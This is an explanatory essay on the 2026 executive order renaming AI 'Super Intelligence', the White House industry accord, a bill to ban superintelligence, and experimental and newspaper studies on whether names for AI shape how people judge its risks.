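The statement works better as a protest than as a rule. It describes superintelligence as AI that can significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks, so a company could train a very dangerous system and truthfully say that people were still better at a few things. The statement also doesn't specify who decides when scientists have reached agreement. Its organizers could fairly answer that a short petition isn't a bill, and that legislators should work out the details.

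Alongside the statement, the institute published a survey in which 64 percent of American adults said that superhuman AI should not be built until it is proved safe and controllable, or should never be built. That figure combines two quite different opinions, and the group that paid for the survey was campaigning on the subject. Even so, the result suggests that companies' new use of the word in their announcements hadn't made the idea popular.

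### From a speech to an order

Trump complained about the name AI in July 2025, at a summit in Washington on the day his administration published *America's AI Action Plan*. "I don't like anything that's artificial," he said. He asked for somebody to change the name and suggested that the technology was really "genius".

Nothing came of this for more than a year. In September 2026, Trump raised the subject at the United Nations General Assembly. *Trump orders US agencies to call AI 'super intelligence'* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that he argued there that "artificial" made the technology sound fake. He then held a poll on Truth Social, his social network, and "super intelligence" beat "superior intelligence" with 65 percent of more than 50,000 votes.

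Voters in that poll could not choose to keep the old name. The polling company YouGov offered that choice in the week of the signing, and Lawler reports that 53 percent of its respondents thought "artificial intelligence" was the better term, against 9 percent for "super intelligence". The two results are compatible because Trump's followers had only picked which new name they preferred.

Trump signed the order about a week after the UN speech. He had spent lunchtime that day discussing the risks of AI with nearly two dozen technology leaders, according to Hindustan Times' *Donald Trump issues order ‘inaugurating era of Super Intelligence’* (2026).

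### What agencies have to do

Executive Order 14434, "Inaugurating the Era of Super Intelligence", requires federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" and "SI" in their official correspondence, public communications, websites, reports, policy papers and other documents that aren't laws. Inside the Suits' *The government stops saying AI* (2026) quotes a clause under which the executive branch "will not acknowledge the usage" of the old terms "in any applicable setting".

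It's unclear what refusing to acknowledge a word involves. If someone requests an agency's records on artificial intelligence, the agency presumably still has to look for them under freedom-of-information law. The order applies only as far as the law permits, and it sets no deadline for agencies to switch terms.

The order has broad exemptions. *Executive Order Rebrands AI as “Super Intelligence”* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley, explains that existing statutes, regulations, contracts, grants and other government documents stay as they are. Only an act of Congress can change the wording of a statute.

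The order defines Super Intelligence as whatever federal law already defines as artificial intelligence. That legal definition, which Congress passed in 2021, covers any machine-based system that can, for objectives set by people, make "predictions, recommendations, or decisions influencing real or virtual environments". A chatbot that proves theorems therefore counts as Super Intelligence under the order. So, apparently, do COMPAS, which predicts whether defendants will commit new crimes, and a spam filter, which decides which messages to hide. The law firm Arnold & Porter stresses in "What's In A Name?" (November 2026) that the legal definition has not changed.

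Trump's order gave Michael Kratsios, his science adviser, 60 days to draft legislation defining Super Intelligence and to consider whether the new definition should replace the existing definition of AI. Wiley expected the draft to build on Kratsios's 23 September speech to the UN Security Council, in which he stressed economic growth and scientific discovery and opposed new international bodies that might hold back innovation.

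The deadline was 28 November, and it is unclear whether Kratsios met it. He only had to send the draft to the president, so he could have finished on time without the public knowing. On 6 December Giella was still using the 2021 definition to explain the term. Even a finished draft would have no legal force until Congress passed it.

### Stated and suspected motives

The administration said that the old name understates what the technology can do. It argues in the order, in a passage quoted by Giella, that today's most advanced systems "do much more than imitate or automate discrete aspects of human intelligence". The argument has some merit, because McCarthy and his colleagues proposed in 1955 to make machines simulate intelligence, and machines that settle problems mathematicians couldn't settle for decades are doing more than that. But it applies only to the best systems, and the order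 gives the same name to all the others.

Trump himself gave a simpler reason after the White House meeting, saying that "artificial" made the technology sound like a hoax. Lawler points out that most Americans already believe AI is real, which is why they worry about it.

Lawler suspects instead that leaders in Washington and Silicon Valley feared a public backlash would slow the technology down, and wanted a name without the bad associations. Communities in both parties' strongholds were organizing against data centers, young workers were anxious about their careers, and people inside the industry kept warning of catastrophe. Political Wire's *Trump Signs Order Renaming AI to ‘Super Intelligence’* (2026) relays a similar reading from Politico, which called the order an effort to rebrand the technology "amid calls to rein in its development".

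The timing supports this, but Trump had disliked the word "artificial" since at least July 2025, and he enjoys renaming things. He had already renamed the Gulf of Mexico and the Department of Defense, neither of which had a reputation like AI's. His taste alone could explain the order, though the executives who went along with it may well have planned to calm the public.

"Super Intelligence" was an odd choice if the aim was to calm people. IBM had chosen "cognitive computing" because it sounded less threatening than AI. Trump's term was the one Bostrom had used for a machine nobody could control, and 100,000 people had asked governments to prohibit superintelligence. Trump seems to have noticed the problem. Giella reports that on 4 December 2026 he said the technology might sometimes be "too super" and called for a little care, then praised the new name as much more accurate.

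### The accord

On the day of the order, six technology executives signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence: Sundar Pichai of Google, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Zuckerberg, Huang and Elon Musk, who signed for xAI. The accord is voluntary, so a company can break it without paying a fine. Deadline, as relayed by Political Wire, called it a "morally binding" pact. Vice President JD Vance praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies instead of regulating them (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*).

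The companies' promises were not clear at first. Inside the Suits, a website that tracks public announcements, could not find the accord's text on the White House site on the evening of 5 October. By then Trump had announced a "Super Intelligence Force" led by four officials, including the director of national intelligence and the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission.

Reuters reported that, according to the White House on 3 December, the six companies had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the month, and that minimum standards for their internal controls were due by 31 January 2027. The auditors will therefore start work a month before there are any standards to check against.

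The companies will presumably pay the auditors. Companies also pay the accountants who audit their finances, but those accountants can lose their licenses or be sued if they approve false figures. It is too early to tell whether auditors under the accord will face similar consequences or be allowed to publish what they find.

The new name seems to have had little to do with the accord. The executives had come to Washington to talk about risks, at a time when voters were angry about data centers, and they would surely have signed just as readily if the accord had called the technology artificial intelligence. But the accord is evidence against the theory that officials who give a technology a flattering name will stop asking its makers for precautions. Trump told *60 Minutes* in November that he didn't mind "guardrails", provided they did not put the country far behind.

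### Who says SI

The government switched slowly at first. On 2 October, Inside the Suits found 45 uses of "AI" and none of "Super Intelligence" on AI.gov, the administration's AI website. By 29 October, the site was titled "SI.gov" and no longer contained "AI". The menu on the White House website had changed from "Lead the World in AI" to "Lead the World in SI", though one link still read "AI.Gov".

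The White House also applied the name retroactively. In its fact sheet on the order, it refers to a "National Super Intelligence Policy Framework" from March 2026, six months before anyone in the government had to use the term, and criticizes the previous administration's "SI policies", but it kept the original title of *America's AI Action Plan*. Anyone who later searches government records for the history of AI policy will need to try both names, and will find some documents under a name they did not originally have.

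Other agencies use both terms. Giella found that the State Department describes Pax Silica, a program to secure the supply chain for AI, as its "flagship effort on Super Intelligence" and uses "AI" four times further down the page. The Energy Department announced awards to advance "the frontiers of Super Intelligence for science", and six of the 12 Office of Science projects it listed have "AI" in their names. The center that tests AI models for the government has also changed its name.

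Companies have been polite about the new name. When Huang said "AI" by mistake at the White House, he corrected himself and added, "I am going to get good at this." A few days later, Musk wrote "Super Intelligence (fka AI)" on X. Several company representatives told Lawler privately that they would say "SI" when meeting the president or working with the federal government, and others did not expect the term to catch on elsewhere. One source compared it with "Gulf of America," a name many oil executives adopted.

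Some politicians refused to use the new name. The day after the order, California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed his own, telling state agencies to keep saying "artificial intelligence" whatever the federal government called it. Ted Lieu, a Democratic congressman from California, wrote on 1 December that Congress would not use "SI" for AI from next year, when his party takes control. He would keep the term's older meaning, using it only for a frontier language model that has reached, or is close to, "the high bar of super intelligence".

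Trump has said that people who still say "artificial intelligence" are "the enemy". In late October he asked when The Wall Street Journal would switch, and announced that the government would soon be "officially BANNING" the old term. He can instruct agencies, but he has no such power over newspapers, states or Congress.

The linguist Tony Thorne asks whether names for technology should depend on "consensus or decree". In *Intelligence(s) rebranded*, Thorne (2026) put the choice between the two names to ChatGPT, which answered that "superintelligence" can make a prediction sound like a description of the present.

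It is too early to say whether the order will work. YouGov ran its survey before people had time to get used to the new name, and asked which term they thought was better, not whether either one frightened them. If Americans become more or less afraid of AI over the next year, it will be hard to separate the effect of the new name from the effects of the accord, the midterm elections, new capabilities and anything that goes wrong. The next president could also quickly revoke the order, as Trump did with Biden's order on AI.

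### Two vocabularies for one thing

Lawyers are more concerned about inconsistent terms in documents than about fear. Dickey's *AI by any other name?* notes that organizations may now see "SI" in federal material while state laws, contracts, company policies and supplier questionnaires still say "AI". Wiley adds that international technical standards also use "AI".

This could matter for safety. Suppose a federal agency asks its suppliers whether their products use Super Intelligence. A small company that sells software for sorting job applications by a predicted score might honestly answer no, because nobody there would call the software superintelligent, even though it meets the government's definition. The agency would then skip its bias checks on the kind of modest program that has discriminated against people in the past.

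The confusion could also help dishonest sellers. Regulators have fined companies for falsely claiming to use AI. A company that advertises its spam filter as Super Intelligence can now point out that the government also calls such software Super Intelligence. The defense might fail, since the Federal Trade Commission considers how customers are likely to understand a claim, but it would make an otherwise easy case harder to win.

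### A bill to ban superintelligence

The same month Trump adopted the name, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which has not become law. As the magazine Reason described it in November 2026, the bill would outlaw superintelligent AI and systems with certain "precursor" traits. It would also pause the development of advanced AI and create a Department of Artificial Intelligence, a name that Trump's order would tell agencies not to use.

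There are now at least four meanings in circulation, all with nearly the same name:

| Term | Who uses it | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Superintelligence | Bostrom | An intellect far beyond the best human minds in practically every field |
| Superintelligence | The October 2025 statement | AI that significantly outperforms all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks |
| Artificial superintelligence | Sanders and Casar's bill | Superintelligent AI, which the bill would ban along with systems that have "precursor" traits |
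| Super Intelligence | The US executive branch | Everything that federal law defines as AI, including spam filters |

A court would easily settle this, because judges apply the law's own definitions and a president can't widen a ban passed by Congress by renaming something else. If the bill became law, Executive Order 14434 would not make running a spam filter punishable by prison.

The public argument is more easily confused by the name. On 6 November Trump wrote that he was "100% in favor of Super Intelligence (SI)", and that many states wanted to get rich from it. In early December Sanders called AI a "national emergency" and again asked Congress to ban superintelligence. Trump was praising an entire industry, while Sanders wanted to prohibit its most dangerous possible product and pause advanced work. Because the two terms sound the same, a voter who heard both men would think they disagreed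 about a single thing. Someone could consistently want more software for detecting cancer and a ban on machines that outthink everyone, but that position is now hard to state briefly.

Either side could take advantage of this with misleading claims. Opponents of the bill could say that Sanders wants to ban SI, which the government uses every day, and supporters could say that the president has begun an era of what Hinton and Bengio asked governments to prohibit. A 2027 survey that asks people whether they support a ban on "super intelligence" will be hard to interpret unless it explains the term.

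The bill adds to the confusion caused by Trump's order. Reason argued in its headline that the bill would criminalize AI that already exists. If that is right, the "precursor" clause extends the ban to AI well below Bostrom's definition of superintelligence, just as the order extended the name. The sponsors may have had a good reason, because a ban that applies only once a superintelligence exists would come too late. Still, people who read the bill's title will underestimate what it covers, and those who read "Super Intelligence" on a government website will overestimate the AI it describes.

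If Congress ever adopted Kratsios's definition, federal law might encourage "Super Intelligence" while making "artificial superintelligence" a crime. That seems unlikely while Lieu's party controls Congress. In November Casar named a narrower ban, on recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI, as a priority for the next Congress. Legislators would still have to decide how much help from AI counts, since it already writes much of the leading companies' code. But they would at least be debating something that companies do, and the bill would not need the word "superintelligence".

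## Whether a name changes how people judge risk

Trump thinks the word "artificial" makes the technology sound fake, and Bender thinks "intelligence" makes software sound as if it has a mind. Both assume that people judge a machine partly by its name. Researchers can test this by describing the same machine to randomly chosen groups of people, using a different name for each group. The groups follow the same news and hold similar opinions on average, so a large difference in their judgments probably comes from the name.

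### One machine, several names

Langer, Hunsicker and colleagues (2021), in *Look! It's a Computer Program! It's an Algorithm! It's AI!*, ran two of the most direct tests. In the first, they gave each of 397 people, most of them British, one of ten terms and no other information. Each person then rated what the term described from 1 to 5 on several qualities, including how much humans can control it.

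"Artificial intelligence" scored 3.52 for control, against 3.91 for "computer program" and 4.22 for "computer". People were also more willing to credit AI with intentions and beliefs, though on average they still disagreed that it had any. The choice of term explained 14 percent of the variation in answers about control and 44 percent of the variation in how familiar the thing seemed. But duller names didn't always score higher for control. "Decision support system" got 3.37, no better than AI, while "robot" got 3.93.

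These differences aren't purely about names, because someone who reads "computer" probably thinks of a laptop, which is easier to control than many AI systems. The same people also judged whether the system would be better or worse than a human at 13 tasks, from predicting the weather to diagnosing mental illness, and the term made no detectable difference to these judgments.

The second test came closer to changing only the name. Another 622 people read a short story about an employee named Chris. In one version, a system judged Chris's work at a customer service center from recordings of phone calls. In the other, the system told Chris which part of a factory machine to check. The researchers called the system by one of six names or replaced it with a human manager, then asked people to rate their trust in the system or manager from 1 to 7.

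| Who or what decides | Trust when judging Chris's work | Trust when assigning Chris a task |
|---|---|---|
| A manager | 4.61 | 5.38 |
| Sophisticated statistical model | 3.67 | 4.60 |
| Algorithm | 3.06 | 4.73 |
| Robot | 3.04 | 5.14 |
| Automated system | 2.77 | 4.86 |
| Computer program | 2.66 | 5.28 |
| Artificial intelligence | 2.48 | 4.94 |

People trusted "artificial intelligence" least to judge Chris's work. It scored 1.19 points below "sophisticated statistical model", nearly a standard deviation, which is a large effect for changing a few words. But people trusted the "sophisticated statistical model" least to assign tasks, so neither name was trusted more for both. The task also mattered more than the name. People trusted "artificial intelligence" 2.46 points more to assign Chris a task than to judge Chris's work.

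Each average comes from only 40 to 48 people, so some of the smaller gaps, such as the one between "algorithm" and "artificial intelligence", could be due to chance. The word "sophisticated" may also have affected the results because it is a compliment, and none of the other names included one.

Even so, the result complicates the case for a plainer name. Ted Chiang suggested "applied statistics" because he thought "artificial intelligence" made people read too much into the machines. In this experiment, giving a machine a statistical name increased people's trust in it for the job they least wanted a machine to do. If the aim is to make workers suspicious of software that grades them, continuing to call it AI might work better.

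### What people think AI is

Baobao Zhang and Allan Dafoe tested names in a June 2018 survey of 2,000 Americans for GovAI, a research center on the governance of AI. They gave each person one of four terms, "artificial intelligence", "automation", "machine learning" or "robotics", and asked which of ten products used that technology. All ten products used AI or machine learning.

According to GovAI's *General attitudes toward AI*, 63 percent of the people asked which products use AI chose virtual assistants such as Siri, and 56 percent chose driverless cars. Most did not choose Google Search, Google Translate or Netflix recommendations. GovAI's *Appendix C* shows that the term used in the question affected answers for nine of the ten products, all except social robots.

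Some of the people who left boxes empty were not paying attention. Only 68 percent of those asked about "robotics" chose industrial robots. But the pattern also fits the AI effect, since people left out the products they used every day.

Zhang and Dafoe also asked people whether "AI", "robots" or "AI and robots" need careful management. More than eight in ten agreed, and the wording made no detectable difference. But few people would probably oppose careful management under any of these names, so the question was a weak test of whether names matter.

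People have different things in mind when they answer questions about AI. In the British survey *Scary Robots*, 25 percent of respondents thought AI meant robots. A later American poll by YouGov found that people aged 45 and over most often associated AI with robotics, while younger adults were more likely to think first of tools that write text.

What people have in mind when they are asked about AI can affect their opinion of it. *What Do People Really Think About AI?*, a newsletter from the research firm Second Raven, describes a survey of 500 American adults in October 2025. Half of them agreed that AI products have more benefits than drawbacks, and 20 percent disagreed. An AI interviewer then asked what they had been thinking about. Among people who had considered only effects on individuals, 62 percent had agreed and 10 percent had disagreed. Among those who had also considered society,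 31 percent had agreed and 39 percent had disagreed.

The survey shows that two people can give opposite answers about "AI" without disagreeing about any particular machine. It doesn't show that thinking about society changed people's minds, because nobody assigned them to think about it. People who already disliked AI may have been more likely to bring up lost jobs.

### AI as a selling point

Investors have rewarded companies for using the name AI, but shoppers seem less keen. In six experiments, Mesut Cicek, Dogan Gursoy and Lu Lu compared descriptions of products and services with and without the term "artificial intelligence". Gursoy told Fortune (2024) that in every case people were less willing to buy when the description said "AI" instead of "high tech". *Using the term 'artificial intelligence' in product descriptions reduces purchase intentions* (2024), a university announcement,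 advises companies to describe a product's features and avoid "AI buzzwords", particularly if the product is risky.

This is some of the best evidence that the name itself puts people off. The researchers attribute the result to a loss of "emotional trust", but they measured that trust instead of changing it, so people may have reported less trust because they already disliked the product. The words "high tech" may also have made the other version more attractive. And the experiments measured what people said they would buy, not what they bought.

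A shopper can also reject an AI refrigerator because it sounds like a gimmick, and that isn't evidence that the shopper thinks it is dangerous.

### Machines that "think"

Critics of the name AI also object to words such as "learn" and "think". *From "AI" to Probabilistic Automation* (2024), which Bender wrote with three colleagues, tested whether such language makes people trust a system more. The researchers gave 954 people descriptions of made-up products, some in human terms and some in mechanical ones. Overall, the human terms did not make people more likely to trust the products, and the type of product seemed to matter more.

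Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, asked about risk more directly. They had Americans read seven or eight pages of articles about either language models or the systems that recommend films and products. Some of those assigned to language models read that nobody fully understands "how they think and make the decisions they do", while others read that nobody fully understands "the mechanisms behind them". A further group read unedited articles about the dangers of AI, one of which compared it to nuclear weapons. Everyone answered questions before and after reading, and the researchers used answers from 815 people.

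The researchers analyzed 13 measures, including who is responsible when AI does harm and whether humans might lose control of it. When they pooled the data for the two technologies, the evidence favored no difference between human-like and mechanical wording on 12 of the measures, including loss of control, and was inconclusive on the other.

The articles about danger clearly changed some answers. The researchers measured the effect with a Bayes factor, which compares how well two hypotheses fit the data. For people's view of AI's overall impact on society, a change fit the data about 147,000 times better than no change. People also became less confident in safety testing, with a Bayes factor of about 37, but this result is less certain because they answered different questions about testing before and after reading.

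Even the frightening articles didn't clearly change people's views on loss of control. The group had only 97 people, so the experiment could have missed a modest effect.

Hou and colleagues point out that wording could still matter when people see it every day for years. Their experiment also tested the language around the name rather than the name itself, since both language-model versions included the phrase "today's AI boom". The results do suggest that an article about AI's dangers affects how readers judge risk more than the verb "think" does.

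### Safety, security and superintelligence

Nobody seems to have published an experiment that compares "AI safety" with "AI security", or one that changes only the word "superintelligence". The poll on Trump's new name didn't ask about danger.

The closest test of official-sounding labels may be a 2025 study by John Dorsch and Ophelia Deroy on the effects of calling the AI in cars "trustworthy" or "reliable". Hou and colleagues report that the study found such language made no overall difference to how people judged the products. But a driver judging a car is in a very different position from a minister deciding what a research institute should study.

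Zhang and Dafoe came a little closer to testing the term "superintelligence". They asked the same people whether they supported developing AI and "high-level machine intelligence", meaning machines that can do almost all economically important work better than typical people. Support for the second was 0.24 points lower on a five-point scale. The difference is small and comes from describing a more capable machine, so it can't show how people would react to a spam filter with the grander name.

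Changes in wording don't always matter much. The AI Policy Institute, an advocacy group, asked Americans several questions about regulation in more than one way, and reports in *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) that support for oversight held up across the versions. The group has an obvious interest in that result, but asking a question in several ways is better than picking the wording that gets the most support.

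### Testing the distraction argument

A name could also change which risks people care about. According to the distraction argument, talk of extinction draws attention away from present harms. In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested this in three experiments with 10,800 people, mostly in the United States.

Some participants saw five news headlines with short introductions about AI as a threat to humanity. Others saw five about present harms such as bias, or five about benefits, and a control group saw none. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that differences in style wouldn't affect the results. In the first experiment, participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various harms. In the second, participants rated how likely the harms were and how serious they would be.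 In the third, participants answered all three questions.

As intended, the extinction headlines raised people's belief that AI could cause a catastrophe, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. Belief that AI could cause present harms also rose, by 0.18 points in the first experiment and 0.12 in the third, though it should have fallen if the headlines had distracted people from those harms. The 0.12-point rise could be chance after a correction for the number of tests.

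One result did point toward distraction. In the second experiment, people who saw the extinction headlines rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. After the correction, this difference fell just short of statistical significance. In the larger third experiment, people who saw those headlines rated the impact 0.11 points higher, a difference that could also be chance. People in all the groups thought AI was more capable of causing present harms than a catastrophe.

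This is good evidence against the idea that fear of extinction displaces people's other fears. But the distraction argument is also about money and officials' time. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) notes that the experiments leave open what happens to funding, expertise and regulation.

It is also hard to show that talk of extinction shifted funding. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) suggests a simpler explanation, that hype and fear grew together because ChatGPT drew investment into AI and the faster development then made people more worried. If so, a critic who saw newspapers full of warnings about extinction while companies poured money into chatbots could wrongly conclude that the warnings had caused the investment.

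Messages about extinction may not even be very good at getting attention. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) tested messages about AI on 1,063 people and found that those about extinction mobilized people least, while those about jobs and children mobilized them most. Some of the researchers work for campaign organizations, so they have practical experience of persuasion but also a stake in the answer. The study varied the topic of the messages but not the name they used for the technology.

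### Thirty years in the New York Times

Experiments last less than an hour, but names stay in use for years, so researchers study longer periods by counting words in newspapers and books. For *Long-Term Trends in the Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence* (2016), Fast and Horvitz searched more than three million New York Times articles published from 1986 to 2016. They collected over 8,000 paragraphs that contained "artificial intelligence", "AI" or "robot", and paid three online workers to mark the hopes and fears in each one.

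"Long-Term Trends in the Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence" found that coverage of AI fell to its lowest point in 1995 and rose sharply from late 2009. Optimistic articles outnumbered pessimistic ones by two or three to one over the whole period. Worry that AI was making too little progress peaked in 1988, when the expert-systems industry was in trouble. The share of AI articles that mentioned loss of control more than tripled between the 1980s and the 2010s.

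That increase is based on only 231 mentions of loss of control in thirty years. The researchers also counted a paragraph if just one of the three workers marked it. When they checked this rule on paragraphs about military uses, about a fifth of those counted didn't express the concern. Requiring two workers to agree would have removed the errors but missed 41 percent of the real examples.

Mentioning a fear isn't the same as having it. The researchers counted the newspaper's 2009 story on Horvitz's AAAI panel as an example of worry about control, even though the panel was skeptical.

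The more serious problem is that Fast and Horvitz chose articles by the name they used for the technology. Suppose a newspaper prints 100 articles a year about these technologies, calls them all AI, and mentions loss of control in 5, or 5 percent. The next year, it prints the same mix of articles but uses "machine learning" instead of "AI" in 60 of those that don't mention loss of control. Of the 40 articles still about "AI", 5 mention loss of control, so the share rises to 12.5 percent even though no more articles mention that fear.

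Relabeling can also hide growing fear. In the 2010s, companies began calling ordinary software "AI" again, which should have added routine articles about AI and lowered the share that mentioned loss of control. The share rose anyway, so the real increase in fear may have been larger than the measured one.

The researchers found only 40 summaries that mentioned AI among the newspaper's article summaries from 1956 to 1986, the first of them from 1977. Concern about AI's effect on jobs first appears in them in the early 1980s. The count leaves out the fears for jobs in the 1960s, because people then talked about automation or cybernation instead of AI.

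Fast and Horvitz found a similar rise in worry about control on the discussion site Reddit from 2010 to 2015, which suggests the trend wasn't limited to one newspaper's editors. But they again looked only at posts containing "artificial intelligence", so this check also misses posts that used only other names.

No later study seems to have continued their count. *Mapping Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) describes a related study by Sanguinetti and Palomo of how news outlets convey "AI anxiety" by presenting AI as opaque and independent of human control. A new count would be especially useful now, because the original ended more than six years before ChatGPT was released.

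### Counting words in books

Google's plots of how often phrases appear in books cover a longer period but are even weaker evidence about fear. Readers of Language Log put the 1980s peak of "artificial intelligence" at around 1986. One of them, Bill Benzon, plotted it against "neural networks" and "machine learning". "Neural networks" overtook "artificial intelligence" in about 1990 and peaked in about 1995, while "machine learning" rose slowly until about 2014 and then quickly overtook both.

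This pattern is a misleading record of one technology replacing another because, as Benzon pointed out, the meaning of "artificial intelligence" also changed. Before about 1995 the term mostly referred to hand-written rules, and in recent books it probably refers to machines that learn. A curve for "expert systems" would be misleading in a different way, because many rule-based programs stayed in use as "business rules" after the older name went out of fashion.

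A book that praises AI also counts the same in these plots as one that attacks it. The plots are therefore very poor evidence of what readers feared, though they are good evidence of when a phrase was popular.

### Separating names from events

These counts can't separate the effect of a name from the effect of the news because both change over time, and adding more articles of the same kind wouldn't solve the problem. When coverage of AI took off in late 2009, neural networks were improving and the AAAI panel had just been in the newspaper. Fast and Horvitz mention both and say that the cause is unclear.

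A pollster could do better by asking the same question repeatedly, using one name for a random half of the people and another name for the rest. Suppose that in January, 50 percent of those asked about "AI" are worried, compared with 44 percent of those asked about "Super Intelligence". After a serious accident, the June figures are 62 and 60 percent:

*effect of the name in January = 44 − 50 = −6 points*

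*effect of the name in June = 60 − 62 = −2 points*

*change from January to June under the old name = 62 − 50 = +12 points*

The new name made people a little calmer, but the accident had a larger effect and removed most of the difference. A pollster who had asked everyone about "AI" in January and "Super Intelligence" in June would have seen worry rise from 50 to 60 percent, and might have concluded that the new name frightened people. The sample would have to be large, because with 500 people in each half, chance alone could easily produce a gap of six points.

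Researchers could also vary several things at once, as *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) did with proposed regulations in seven countries. It found that people on average preferred safety to innovation and government authority to private authority. A similar experiment could describe machines that differ in name, ability, owner and safety record. This would show how much the name matters compared with what the machine can do, a comparison most of these studies leave out.

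Newspaper studies can avoid this problem by choosing articles by technology instead of by name. A researcher could collect every article about speech recognition or driverless cars, whatever the reporter called the technology, and compare articles from the same week that used different names. But a reporter who is already worried about a technology may be more likely to call it "AI".

Trump's order may have created a natural experiment, because federal agencies now have to say "Super Intelligence" while California agencies have to say "artificial intelligence". But Californians hear both names, and their state differs from the rest of the country in many other ways, including how many of its residents work for AI companies.

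The most useful experiment would involve funders, since most of these studies asked only members of the public. A foundation could give its reviewers research proposals that were identical except for the title, with "AI safety" in half the titles and "AI security" in the other half, and compare the scores. The reviewers would have to agree beforehand to be tested without knowing what the test was about. The experiment would cost very little compared with the grants themselves, and it would directly measure whether a name affects who gets funded.
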